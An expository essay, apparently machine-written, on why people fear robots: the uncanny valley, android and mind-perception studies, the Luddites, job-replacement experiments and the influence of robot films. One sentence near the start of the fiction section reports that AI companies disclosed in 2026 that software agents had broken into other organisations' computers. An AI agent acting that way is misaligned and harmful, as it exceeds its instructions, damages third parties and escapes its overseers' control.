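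### Mori's curve

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori graphed how much affinity people feel for something, or how familiar it seems, against how closely it resembles a human being. The line rises from industrial robots to more humanlike ones, drops steeply just before full human likeness, and then climbs again to a healthy person. The dip is known as the uncanny valley, and Mori thought that movement would make it deeper.

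Mori had no data and drew his curve as a hypothesis. It differs from Jentsch's account, in which a closer likeness makes an automaton more disturbing. If Mori is right, engineers could solve the problem by making the likeness perfect.

To confirm the whole curve, researchers would have to show that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, then recoil, then warm to them again. Three or four robots aren't enough, because researchers need examples along the whole scale, including some that people can barely tell from a human. Those are the hardest to obtain.

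Science News Explores' *This brain region may make lifelike robots creep you out* describes a 2019 study in which 21 volunteers lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of people and robots. The robots ranged from very machine-like to nearly human, and the researchers had slightly distorted some of the people's features. Science News' *This brain region may be why some robots send chills* reports that the researchers found a brain region that may be responsible for people's unease at some robots. However, knowing where in the brain this reaction occurs does not explain what about the robot causes it.

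People also differ in how strongly they react. In a University of Cambridge news release, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten, one of the researchers, says that no single design will suit or scare everyone. She calls the study the first to show such differences in the strength of the effect. But *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) cites an earlier American study in which MacDorman and Entezari found that androids seemed eerier to people who considered humans and robots mutually exclusive categories. It also mentions a study of 24 people who met an android called Geminoid HI-1, in which 45 of their 70 comments included some positive feeling. So even a robot that would fall near the dip in Mori's curve doesn't repel everyone, at least when people meet it in person.

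### What might cause the unease

Researchers have proposed several causes, which could operate together but make different predictions.

| Possible cause | Why it would disturb people | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Violated expectations | A lifelike face makes people expect lifelike movement | Jerky movement is worse in an android than in a robot on wheels |
| Signs of disease or death | Pale skin or a stiff face reminds people of illness or a corpse | A healthy-looking android causes little unease |
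| Uncertain category | People can't tell whether they are looking at a person or a thing | A clear label helps |
| Threat to human distinctiveness | A convincing copy makes humans seem less special | A perfect copy is worst, even with a label |
| Apparent feeling | People believe that machines can't feel | A plain metal box that seems to suffer is disturbing too |

Müller, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *I, Robot*, explain violated expectations in terms of prediction error. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect next. People expect a very humanlike robot to move like a living body. If it moves mechanically, the prediction fails badly, and they feel uneasy or afraid. This would explain why an industrial arm can jerk about without seeming uncanny, since nobody expects it to move like a person.

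Mori's graph supports the idea that humanlike robots remind people of death, because he put a corpse in the dip. Freud also connected death with the uncanny, and thought that people's feelings about death had hardly changed since the earliest times. Neither tested the idea. Researchers could do so by showing people equally humanlike androids that differ only in skin colour or the stiffness of their faces.

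Ferrari and colleagues suggest giving androids a tattoo or special clothing so that people can identify them. Such a mark could help to separate two explanations for the unease, because it should reassure people who are only uncertain what they are looking at, but not those who feel that a human-looking machine threatens human distinctiveness. Ferrari and colleagues doubt that a mark would be enough, because people would still see a mixture of human and mechanical features.

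### Robots that could pass for people

Ferrari and colleagues based their explanation on research about human groups. People like their own groups to be distinct from others, and they can be harsh towards impostors. In one study, gay participants thought a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred the boundary between the groups. Someone might also mistake an android for a human, even though the android doesn't choose to deceive anybody.

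To test this, Ferrari and colleagues showed Italian participants photographs of mechanical robots, humanoids and androids. The mechanical robots included a four-legged machine used at the Fukushima nuclear plant. The humanoids were obviously machines. One of the androids was built to look like the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick.

In the first study, each of 182 people saw one type of robot. They rated how much they agreed that it seemed to lessen the value of human existence, that it could damage relations between people, that it could easily serve evil purposes, and that it would soon control humans. The average was the robot's "damage" score. In the second study, 51 psychology students saw all three types and also rated how much each one blurred the boundary between humans and machines. On the seven-point scales, 4 was neutral.

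| Type of robot | Damage (first study) | Damage (second study) | Blurring the boundary (second study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 2.19 | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Humanoid | 2.62 | 3.08 | 2.72 |
| Android | 3.23 | 4.16 | 4.47 |

Androids had the highest scores each time. In the first study, mediation analysis suggested that human looks explained the differences in the damage people expected. In the second, looks explained much of why androids blurred the boundary, and that blurring explained part of the expected damage.

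These results suggest that uncertainty is not the whole explanation. In the second study, the researchers told the students that every picture showed a real robot, so the students had no reason to wonder whether the androids were people. The students still expected more damage from androids than from the other robots.

The results are weaker evidence that people are afraid of androids. Participants in the first study disagreed, on average, that androids would do these kinds of damage, and those in the second were close to neutral. Seeing all three types side by side may have drawn the students' attention to the differences. The damage score also combines a loss of human value, which is an identity threat, with robots taking control, which is more like a realistic threat. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that the pattern was similar for each statement.

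The measure of human looks is also flawed, because one of its three statements, that the robot looked "too much like a human", is already a complaint. People who disliked an android might agree with both this statement and the ones about damage because of that dislike.

Müller and colleagues repeated the research with 182 participants in three new studies. Most were young women at a Dutch university, so the sample was about as narrow as the Italian students'. In all three studies, blurred boundaries again explained why people expected more damage from more humanlike robots. In the third study, which used new photographs, human looks no longer explained the difference in blurring between mechanical robots and humanoids, but they still explained why androids stood out.

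Neither team studied robots that people could touch or talk to. The photographs also can't show whether Mori's curve climbs again, because none of the studies compared androids with actual humans. The more human a robot looked, the more damage people expected from it, as Jentsch's account of automata would suggest, but expected damage is a different measure from Mori's affinity.

### Machines that seem to feel

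Some machines disturb people without looking human, perhaps because they seem to have a mind. Psychologists who study mind perception distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. According to Müller and colleagues, people usually credit robots with a moderate amount of agency but no experience. So a robot that appeared to be in pain would contradict these beliefs more than one that planned a route.

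In 2012 Gray and Wegner found that people were more unnerved by machines described as able to feel than by those described as able to act. The machines' looks can't explain this, since the difference came from the descriptions. Ferrari and colleagues add that in the same research, a humanoid robot called Kaspar seemed creepier when people thought it could experience and understand emotions.

Ferrari and colleagues' own study appears to contradict this. Participants thought that androids could feel slightly more than other robots could, but this didn't explain why androids seemed more damaging. Participants rated androids' capacity to feel at only 2.39 out of 7 on average, so most evidently doubted that the robots in the photographs felt much at all. The study therefore could not show how they would react to a robot they believed was suffering.

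Müller and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured agency and experience in their last two studies. They compared the three types of robots in pairs to see whether either quality helped to explain the blurred boundary. Only one of six comparisons suggested that one did in one study, a result they admit could be due to chance, and three of six did in the other. They suspect that participants may not have been able to imagine the robots in the photographs having minds.

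What people know about a robot can change how they see it. Science of Intelligence's *Friendly or hostile?* reports experiments in which researchers told participants that a robot had behaved helpfully or harmfully. The participants then quickly saw mental states and emotional expressions in its face, even though the face was the same.

Stein and Ohler also used descriptions in a 2017 study of what they called the "uncanny valley of mind". Participants in virtual reality watched two digital characters respond to each other emotionally. The researchers described the characters as controlled by either people or a computer, and their behaviour as either scripted or autonomous. According to Müller and colleagues, the characters became eerier especially when participants believed they were autonomous artificial intelligences. One possible reason is that viewers can attribute a scripted character's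 sympathy to whoever wrote the script, but when no person wrote or controls what the character does, the sympathy seems to come from the machine.

Apparent feeling may not always make robots more disturbing. Ferrari and colleagues mention other researchers who suggest that people would accept robots more readily if the robots showed empathy. They propose that people want a robot's behaviour to match its looks, so emotions might seem more natural in an android than in a machine on tracks.

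The studies by Müller and colleagues offer only mixed support for this. In one, participants who saw more feeling in the mechanical robots also expected more damage from them (a correlation of .49), but there was no clear link for androids. In the next, the link for mechanical robots was weaker (.25), and a clear link also appeared for androids (.31).

Unease is also only one possible reaction to a robot that seems to feel, since some people might want to protect it.

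### Eerie and dangerous are different

Gray and Wegner's finding seems hard to reconcile with the 2017 experiment by Złotowski and colleagues. In that experiment, people felt more threatened by robots that supposedly acted on their own, and the robots didn't need to feel anything to have this effect.

But the two studies measured different reactions. Gray and Wegner asked how unnerving a machine was, while Złotowski and colleagues asked how threatening robots were. A machine that can disregard commands is dangerous whether or not it has feelings. A doll that whimpers when someone puts it in a drawer might be very eerie, but it can't hurt anyone. Jentsch's traveller is unnerved when a log moves, then feels threatened when it turns out to be a snake.

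Gray and Wegner also compared feeling with acting, so their result doesn't rule out that a machine's ability to act is somewhat unnerving too. Researchers could settle this by describing the same robot to different groups as able to act, able to feel, both or neither, and asking each group how eerie it is and how much harm it might do.

Findings also conflict on whether robots threaten human distinctiveness. In the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues, autonomy increased the perceived threat to human identity, whereas Müller and colleagues found no consistent evidence that a robot's apparent agency blurs the boundary between humans and machines. The use of photographs may again explain the lack of consistent evidence, because they show what a robot looks like but not what it can do. When researchers in China described robots' abilities in words, people who read about capable robots did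 see the boundary as more blurred.

### Changing what counts as human

The Chinese study, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025), is about how people respond when they feel that robots are becoming too similar to them. Its three experiments had 920 participants. In the first, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. A second group read that robots still had very little, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the four-legged Spot as examples, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from more essential for robots (1) to more essential for humans (7).

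People who had read about capable robots gave an average rating of 4.65, compared with 5.20 for those who had read about limited robots and 5.01 for those who had read nothing. All three groups still considered these abilities more essential for humans, but the group that had read about machines with these abilities did so less strongly.

The second experiment also measured how much robots seemed to blur the boundary between themselves and humans. This perceived threat averaged 5.10 out of 7 among people who had read about capable robots and 4.09 among the rest. The threat accounted for part of the drop in the importance of agency, although the estimated effect was small and its range of uncertainty nearly included zero. In the third experiment, the researchers changed the threat directly by telling some people that robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency and telling others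 that it wasn't. The first group rated agency as slightly less essential for humans. Ratings of the capacity to feel barely changed in either experiment.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* explains this as "social creativity". When a group loses its advantage in some ability, its members can protect their pride by deciding that the ability never mattered much. Ferrari and colleagues cite the robotics researcher Frédéric Kaplan, who observed that people stop thinking of chess as a typically human skill once robots can play it. If people adjust this way, a threat to their identity may fade even if the robots don't change.

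These experiments have a weakness, however, because people rated whether an ability was more essential for humans *versus* robots. Someone who has just read that robots can plan may decide that planning is essential for a robot, and so choose a lower number, without valuing human planning any less. Earlier studies also found a different pattern, in which people placed more value on abilities that robots lacked but didn't devalue the ones that robots had. The paper attributes this to differences in the experiments, including the use of abilities that humans and robots have long shared, such as computation.

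The Chinese experiments only partly support a possible link with Gray and Wegner's results. If people come to accept that machines can plan, the ability to feel may be one of the few things left that seems to make humans special, and a machine that appeared to feel would threaten that too. But participants who felt that robots were too similar to humans did not value feeling more highly.

### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

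A robot can also raise expectations by behaving like a person. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied what happens when such a robot then behaves badly. They used Pepper, a commercial humanoid that nobody would mistake for a human.

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a robot controlled by a hidden person. For half of them, the robot made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh". For the other half, it said the same things but stayed still and gave none of these signals. The men chatted with it about subjects such as travel and music. They also chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings, and Pepper tried to change their minds.

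The first two sessions went smoothly. In the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and asked the men to repeat themselves. Meanwhile the researchers recorded brain activity with a sensor on the forehead, measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, asked about trust and counted how often the men took Pepper's advice.

Trust fell sharply for both versions of the robot, and Pepper's influence on decisions fell by more than half. But when the expressive robot made mistakes, activity increased in areas of the men's brains that people use to reason about other minds, which did not happen when the motionless robot made the same mistakes. The researchers conclude that the men treated the expressive robot's errors as rude behaviour and the motionless robot's errors more as technical faults.

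Oxytocin, often called the "love hormone", was highest in the men who trusted the expressive robot least during its mistakes. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write that the hormone was associated with suspicion rather than affection. Their analysis linking brain activity, oxytocin, trust and influence was exploratory, so the proposed causal chain needs further testing.

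Ayaz and colleagues explain that errors damaged trust whether or not the robot was expressive, but that its expressiveness changed how people's brains dealt with the errors. This fits the reported results better than the abstract's claim that expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust". It is also consistent with the advice in George Mason University's account to aim for an appropriate level of trust in robots rather than the highest possible.

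This study measured trust rather than fear, and a man who stops taking a robot's advice about paintings isn't necessarily afraid of it. But it supports part of the violated-expectations explanation, because people seem to apply social rules to a robot that behaves socially, even when its body is obviously a machine's. Mori's curve doesn't cover this case, because the robot's face and body were the same for both groups and only its behaviour differed.

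## Do people fear the machine or what its owners will do with it?

A worker who finds nothing eerie about a robot can still fear what her employer will do with it. People who worry that robots will take their jobs may fear losing their income, their self-worth and other people's respect, or their power to bargain with whoever owns the machines. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, fought mainly over wages and terms of work. In experiments published in 2019, most participants said they would rather lose their own job to a robot than to another person, because it would hurt their self-worth less. But they also thought robots were the greater threat to their future income.

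### What the Luddites were fighting about

In *Writings of the Luddites*, Binfield (2004) rejects the common use of "Luddite" to mean anyone who dislikes new technology. The Luddites were mostly skilled workers in the Midlands and the north of England. Their employers were using machines run by less skilled people to lower wages and make inferior goods.

In Nottinghamshire, stocking knitters objected to wide knitting frames, which produced cheap fabric to be cut and sewn into stockings, while good stockings were knitted in one piece. The knitters also objected to "colts", workers who had not completed the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. In February 1811, knitters broke into workshops and disabled the wide frames by removing wires, without destroying the machines. They began smashing frames in March. That December they negotiated with their employers over wages, piece rates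 and frame rents, partly through the local newspapers.

The knitters were also struggling with high food prices and the loss of foreign markets, which closed when the government barred trade with Napoleonic France and its allies. Binfield argues that machinery alone can't have been the main cause of their anger, because the attacks stopped after the government lifted the trade ban, employers made some concessions and food prices fell. But the government also used spies and soldiers against the Luddites, so some may have stopped out of fear.

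Workers had few legal ways to put pressure on employers. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* points out that Parliament had banned trade unions and collective bargaining in 1799. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called attacks on machines "collective bargaining by riot". An employer with a broken machine couldn't bring in other people to run it during a dispute. Workers attacked other property too. In 1802, cloth workers in Wiltshire burned the hayricks, barns and dog kennels of unpopular employers.

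Two of Hobsbawm's examples suggest that workers cared who owned a machine. In 1814, Nottingham's town clerk described a strike against a firm whose knitters mostly owned their frames, so they could just stop work. Most other firms rented frames to their workers, and the clerk thought that breaking those frames was perhaps the most effective way to put pressure on the owners. In Lancashire in 1778–80, rioters spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. This choice suggests that they weren't afraid of machinery in general.

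The croppers of Yorkshire objected more directly to a machine, the new shearing frame. They trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and the frame did the same job but required less skill. Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* argues that such machines threatened to make skilled workers dependent on the machines. A cropper could therefore lose his income, standing and bargaining power at once.

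Later historians have found a wider range of motives. According to *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, Maxine Berg argues that some earlier hostility to machines came from the displacement of women workers, while John Rule connects resistance with the defence of apprenticeship. Apprenticeship kept wages up by limiting entry to a trade, and it gave those who completed it a recognised position.

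### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

An employee who loses her job loses her wages whether the company replaces her with a robot or another person. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) reports 11 studies, with about 2,000 people in Europe and North America, on whether people mind one kind of replacement more than the other.

*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) describes the first studies, in which participants imagined a company that planned to replace its staff with either new employees or robots. Of those who imagined watching from outside, 67% preferred the company to hire new people, compared with only 40% of those who imagined being on the staff. The researchers found the same reversal in a later study, when they measured sadness, anger and frustration.

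Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports that people who had recently become unemployed reacted similarly to those who only imagined losing a job. The team also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers. According to Big Think, a third of them expected technology to replace them soon, yet they too would rather lose their jobs to robots than to people.

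The researchers attribute the reversal to self-worth. People compare themselves with other people more than with machines. A woman who loses her job to another person may conclude that the other person is better than she is, but she needn't feel like a bad worker if she loses it to a robot. Participants also felt less threatened when they imagined losing their job to a person who relied on artificial intelligence, perhaps because they gave the technology some of the credit.

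This kind of self-worth differs from the identity threat in the android studies. A capable robot might make humans in general seem less special while sparing a particular worker the humiliation of losing to a human rival.

The same participants, however, thought that robots threatened their economic future more than human replacements did. A bookkeeper who loses her job to another bookkeeper can apply to other firms, but if she loses it to a machine, those firms may be buying the machine too. The participants preferred robots only as a choice between two ways of losing a job, and they expected the one that hurt their pride less to do more lasting damage to their prospects.

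Fuchs suggests that people who have lost jobs to robots may need new skills more than help with their self-esteem. Workers consider automation more dangerous than outsourcing in the long run, but he thinks employee representatives might resist automation less. The studies didn't test this prediction.

### Jobs that need feeling

How comfortable people are with robot workers also depends on the type of work. *Botsourcing and Outsourcing* (Waytz and Norton, 2014) reports six experiments with Americans who did small paid tasks on the website Mechanical Turk. In the first, 103 people rated their comfort with robots taking over tasks that needed thinking, such as solving problems, and tasks that needed feeling, such as judging emotions. The average rating was 3.17 out of 7 for thinking tasks and 2.57 for feeling tasks. In the second, 266 people each considered only one type of task, and the averages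 were 2.39 for thinking and 1.75 for feeling. All four averages were below the scale's midpoint of 4, so people were, on average, uncomfortable with robots doing either type of work.

In the third experiment, 54 people read about six jobs, including heart surgeon, accountant and translator. For each job, some read a description that emphasised thought, and others read one that emphasised emotion. Participants were more comfortable with robots replacing humans when the description emphasised thought (4.01 compared with 3.34). Since the job was the same in both versions, lost wages can't easily explain the difference. People seem to object to robots doing emotional work partly because they consider that work human.

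But they were more willing to accept some robots for such work than others. Of 167 participants in the fifth experiment, 86% preferred a robot that seemed capable of feeling to a more machine-like one for jobs such as social work. A small majority (57%) also found it creepier, although that result could be due to chance. A robot's apparent feelings may be unsettling in general but useful in a job that calls for sympathy. Waytz and Norton ran these experiments before chatbots became common, and people may now have different views about which jobs suit humans and which suit machines.

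### Have robots taken people's jobs?

Americans in the Breakwater and YouGov survey expected robots to take other people's jobs but not their own, and thought this would start within five years. Steve Weber, a partner at Breakwater, told Semafor that robotics still feels "a little bit distant" to people. Most respondents would be comfortable with robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, where customers rarely see them, but only 39% would be comfortable with them at the self-checkout.

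Respondents may be right, since robots could replace a million American workers without affecting most people's jobs. Their answers also fit the replacement experiments, where people minded robots most when thinking about someone else's job.

Forecasts of job losses are often much larger than any losses researchers have measured. Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, cite the well-known prediction that machines could take over 47% of American jobs, and Reynolds cites an official estimate that 1.5 million British workers are at high risk. Both figures describe work that machines might do rather than actual job losses.

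Evidence of job losses comes mainly from industrial robots. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2017 that each additional robot in the United States eliminated three to six jobs. They also found that wages fell, which could mean that workers had less bargaining power or that more people were competing for the remaining jobs. Xu and colleagues also cite research on 33 mostly wealthy countries that linked robots and artificial intelligence with higher unemployment. These findings support the fear that robots displace some workers, but they can't show how many jobs humanoids or delivery robots will replace, and they don't support the idea that most people will soon be out of work.

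Robots can also make work worse for people who keep their jobs. The Economist's *Machines might not take your job. But they could make it worse* describes research by Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev, which found that robots in industry made jobs feel less meaningful to workers of all ages and skill levels. Americans who correctly expect to keep their jobs may therefore still underestimate how much robots will affect them.

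### How fear of robots may affect the treatment of people

People sometimes apply their ideas about robots to human workers. In Waytz and Norton's last set of experiments, Americans imagined being chief executives who had to send jobs abroad. They rated the average Chinese citizen as more robotic than the average Australian (4.05 compared with 1.74 out of 7), and preferred to send jobs that require thinking to China and jobs that require feeling to Australia. They made similar distinctions between Germans and Spaniards, and between the English and the Irish.

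Feeling threatened by robots may also make people treat colleagues more like tools. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Perceived Robot Threat on Workplace Objectification*, tested this in eight studies with 3,422 people in China. Participants rated statements such as "I would treat colleagues as a tool" on a seven-point scale. In one correlational study of 1,226 employees at three robot companies, those who felt more threatened by robots scored slightly higher on this scale (correlations of .15 for realistic threat and .18 for identity threat). The correlations were similarly weak in a second study of 405 students, who imagined their future colleagues.

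The other six studies were experiments. Some participants read one of the two articles about robots and jobs used in the experiments on hierarchy. Others wrote about how robots might threaten or help them.

The 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues reports eight more studies, this time on helping. Five were experiments and three were correlational. In two large European polls, of 27,901 and 26,751 people, fear of robots was weakly linked to lower national rates of charitable behaviour and to less individual support for humanitarian aid. The first link is particularly hard to interpret, because the researchers matched each person's fear with the average generosity of a whole country. Among 148 Chinese adults, those who felt more threatened also cared less about helping others.

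The table gives the average scores from the experiments that used seven-point scales.

| Measure | Participants | Low-threat group | High-threat group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating colleagues as tools | 401 employed adults | 3.32 | 3.54 |
| Treating colleagues as tools | 297 employed adults | 2.64 | 2.85 |
| Treating colleagues as tools | 349 employed adults (identity threat) | 2.85 | 3.11 |
| Treating colleagues as tools | 330 employed adults (identity threat) | 2.88 | 3.23 |
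| Treating colleagues as tools | 214 students (identity threat) | 3.00 | 3.18 |
| Treating colleagues as tools | 200 employed adults (identity threat) | 3.10 | 3.32 |
| Willingness to help | 270 adults | 5.44 | 5.20 |
| Willingness to help | 270 adults | 5.11 | 4.86 |
| Willingness to help | 400 adults (answers about outsiders) | 4.26 | 3.76 |
| Willingness to help | 270 adults | 5.79 | 5.60 |

The differences are consistent but small. Even the threatened groups disagreed, on average, with treating colleagues as tools, and most of the differences were only just statistically significant. The two papers also share several authors, so other teams should repeat the work.

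In the study of 400 people, half named someone they felt close to as a member of their own group, and half named an outsider. Those who had read the threatening article were less willing to help the outsider, but just as willing to help the insider. In the last experiment, 161 people at a university wrote letters of encouragement to children in poor, remote areas. Those who had first written about the threat from robots wrote letters about 40% shorter than those who had written about robots helping. Only this experiment measured what people did rather than what they said, but the difference in length was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for participants' beliefs about robots' minds.

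Xu, Wang and colleagues argue that people objectify coworkers to regain a sense of control, since a tool is easier to deal with than a person with wishes. They also found that the threat to human identity mattered more than the threat to jobs. In two experiments, participants who had written about robots becoming too human objectified coworkers significantly more than the comparison group did, while those who had written about losing their jobs did not. However, the identity exercise raised people's sense of danger to jobs and safety at least as much as the job exercise did, so it may have had a stronger effect because it was more alarming overall.

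Robots might also bring people together. In *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced*, Jackson and colleagues (2020) ask whether robot workers could remind people of what all humans have in common. According to the Chinese researchers, Jackson's team found that thinking about robots reduced prejudice between human groups. The team also found that explicit prejudice had risen in the countries that automated fastest over 42 years, partly because of rising unemployment. The Chinese experiments used much the same articles and found no greater sense of common humanity. Their participants filled in a questionnaire about the threat from robots straight after reading, which may have made the danger more vivid. Perhaps robots unite people only when they don't threaten anyone's job.

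### The people who operate robots

Some robots that seem to replace a worker only move the work to a person elsewhere. Home and delivery robots can depend on remote operators, who watch through a robot's cameras and take control when it gets stuck. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" method used in laboratory studies, where a hidden person controls the robot, but the remote operators do it as a job rather than for an experiment.

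A remote operator may make a robot less frightening, since many people prefer equipment that a human at least partly controls. But it may also make the robot more frightening, because someone who is happy to have a machine in her bedroom may not want a stranger looking through its camera. Privacy was already the German students' most common worry about the home robot VIVA, even though their story had no remote operator. If there is an operator, the owner has reason to ask who is watching, what the company records and how long it keeps the recordings.

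Remote operation also lets companies outsource work that once had to be done in person. A company could pay an operator in a poorer country to clean a house in a richer one. The local cleaner might think she had lost her job to a robot, when she had actually lost it to a person who was paid less. Judging by the replacement experiments, she would probably feel worse if she knew this. The operator may also be in a weak position, because the company could use recordings of her work to help train a robot that no longer needs her.

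### Is it capitalism that people fear?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, among others, argues that most fears of technology are really fears of how capitalism will use it. On this view, workers who say they are afraid of robots are afraid of employers who want to use robots to cut wages and jobs.

Brian Merchant, who wrote a book about the Luddites, tells National Geographic that they were protesting against owners' use of technology to erode wages and leave workers "subservient to bosses". The Lancashire rioters who spared small spinning jennies apparently objected to factories rather than to spinning machines. Hobsbawm calls such cases resistance to the machine in the hands of the capitalist, but cautions that these workers were far from understanding the economic system that was coming.

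Some employers were hostile to machines as well. Wool manufacturers in Rossendale, Lancashire, passed resolutions against power looms several years before workers smashed them. During the farm labourers' revolt of 1830, some Wiltshire farmers put their own threshing machines outside for the rioters to destroy. Small manufacturers had reason to fear larger competitors who could afford more machines. That is also a fear of how capitalism uses technology, so it fits Chiang's argument even though these people owned the machines.

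Modern workers' fears are more mixed. In the Finnish team's survey of people who had worked with robots, just under half of the mentions (243 of 509) fell into the three categories that most clearly concern employers' decisions: job loss and role changes, extra work and costs, and ethics. Even that share may overstate the support for Chiang's claim, since someone can worry about losing her job without blaming the robot's owner. Many of the other answers were about breakdowns, injuries or missing human company. The most common worry in the Hexagon survey was hacking or misuse, which is largely a fear of people who don't own the robot.

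Governments can also be dangerous owners, as they are in *R.U.R.* Even in a country with no private companies, the police could use robots against protesters.

Changing who owns the robots would probably ease some fears more than others. A cropper who owned a shearing frame would have kept the profits and had no employer to bargain with, but his skill with the hand shears would still have lost much of its value. An android would look just as human if its co-workers owned it instead of a corporation. People can also be afraid of their own household robot if it doesn't stop when they tell it to.

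## Do fiction and news exaggerate the danger?

Stories exaggerate the danger that a robot will attack people on purpose, but there is little good evidence that they make audiences much more afraid. Robots have killed far fewer American workers than other machines have. The victims were usually within reach of a robot that could not sense them. Most of these deaths happened in factories, so they can't show how dangerous humanoids in homes will be. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their software agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which is a better reason than any film to worry about machines that go beyond their instructions.

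### Asimov's complaint

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's novel. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he complained that the stories he read when he was young kept repeating a plot in which a robot destroys its builder. He also disliked the implied moral that people should not have sought the knowledge to build it. He accepted that knowledge can be dangerous, but argued that people deal with the danger by adding safeguards, such as a handle on a knife or insulation on a wire. He therefore gave his fictional robots rules against harming anyone.

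A robot needs better safeguards than a knife, though, because it moves by itself and its safeguards have to work even when no one is paying attention. Asimov's stories also give the public some grounds for suspicion. In the stories, ordinary people expect robots to replace or dominate them, and manufacturers try to calm them, sometimes by hiding the truth. Anyone who found out would have good reason to trust the manufacturers less. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about artificial intelligence, calls Asimov's rules "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to them.

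Rebellion is only one of the dangers in such stories. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear | How it might apply to robots |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | A woman replaces her failing body with machinery and no longer feels like herself |
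| Ease: a life without work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Robots do every job, and nobody needs people's skills |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another | A man prefers his robot companion to his friends |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on people | A government's robot soldiers stop taking orders |

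According to Cave and Dihal, each hope turns into its paired fear when people lose control of the machines. A general with an army of robots has power over his enemies only as long as the robots obey him. *R.U.R.* contains at least two of the pairs, since Domin promises a life without work and governments buy robots as soldiers. The classification covers what people have imagined, but not how many readers share each fear or whether they learned it from stories.

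### Do robot films make viewers more afraid?

Paul Scharre, who has written a book about autonomous weapons, wonders whether people would fear such weapons if James Cameron had not made the *Terminator* films. The Estonian defence research centre ICDS (2018) quotes him and claims that science fiction has influenced the public. Surveys have produced conflicting results even on whether viewers of science fiction are more or less afraid, although many people find its influence obvious.

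In the 2015 Chapman survey, Americans who watched more science fiction were very slightly more afraid of robots and AI. Riek, Adams and Robinson found the opposite in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (2011). They asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them a shortened version of the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes (a correlation of −.28). Those who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *Wall-E*, which all have likeable robots, were slightly more positive than those who had not. But people who had seen *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* were not significantly more negative.

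Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, asked 379 people aged 60 to 86 to list up to three films with robots that they remembered. People who recalled more films were less anxious about robots. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, this was true even if the robots were threatening. Those who remembered humanlike robots, or robots they felt sorry for, also had more positive attitudes toward robots.

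These two surveys can't show that the films reassured anyone, because people who already like machines are more likely to watch films about them. Riek and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is worse in their sample because almost half of the participants filled in the questionnaire at a London event where guests dressed up for a screening of *Blade Runner*. Memory could also explain the results for older adults. Everyone in that survey named at least one film, and those who named three may have had better memories, which might also make them more confident about using new devices. Sundar told Penn State that humanlike looks and sympathy in film robots "reduce anxiety", but a survey taken at one time can't establish this.

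*Optimus Primed* (2020) repeated part of the older adults' study with 410 Americans of all ages. They named up to nine robot characters and then watched a video of RoboThespian, a real humanoid robot. The number of characters they named did not predict how they judged the robot, but the published statistics imply that this test included only 49 of the participants, so it could easily have missed a modest link. People who remembered more sympathetic and better-behaved characters were slightly more likely to trust the robot and to accept an invitation to work with it.

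Participants in the study also explained what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. Most described tasks, programming and how robots compare with humans. Their descriptions had no detectable connection with how many robot characters they could name or how they felt about them, so someone who remembers the Terminator can evidently still describe a robot as a machine that carries out its program.

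### Experiments with films

Researchers can separate a film's effect from viewers' tastes by choosing who watches it. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, journalists interview a man who says he has invented a time machine.

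Students who saw the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a care robot might do, by about one point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were no more willing overall to use such a robot. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which a clearer idea helps people connect robots with their own lives, which makes them more willing to use one. Only the film was randomly assigned, so the evidence for both of these steps is correlational. Students who already liked robots may have found it easier to imagine living with one.

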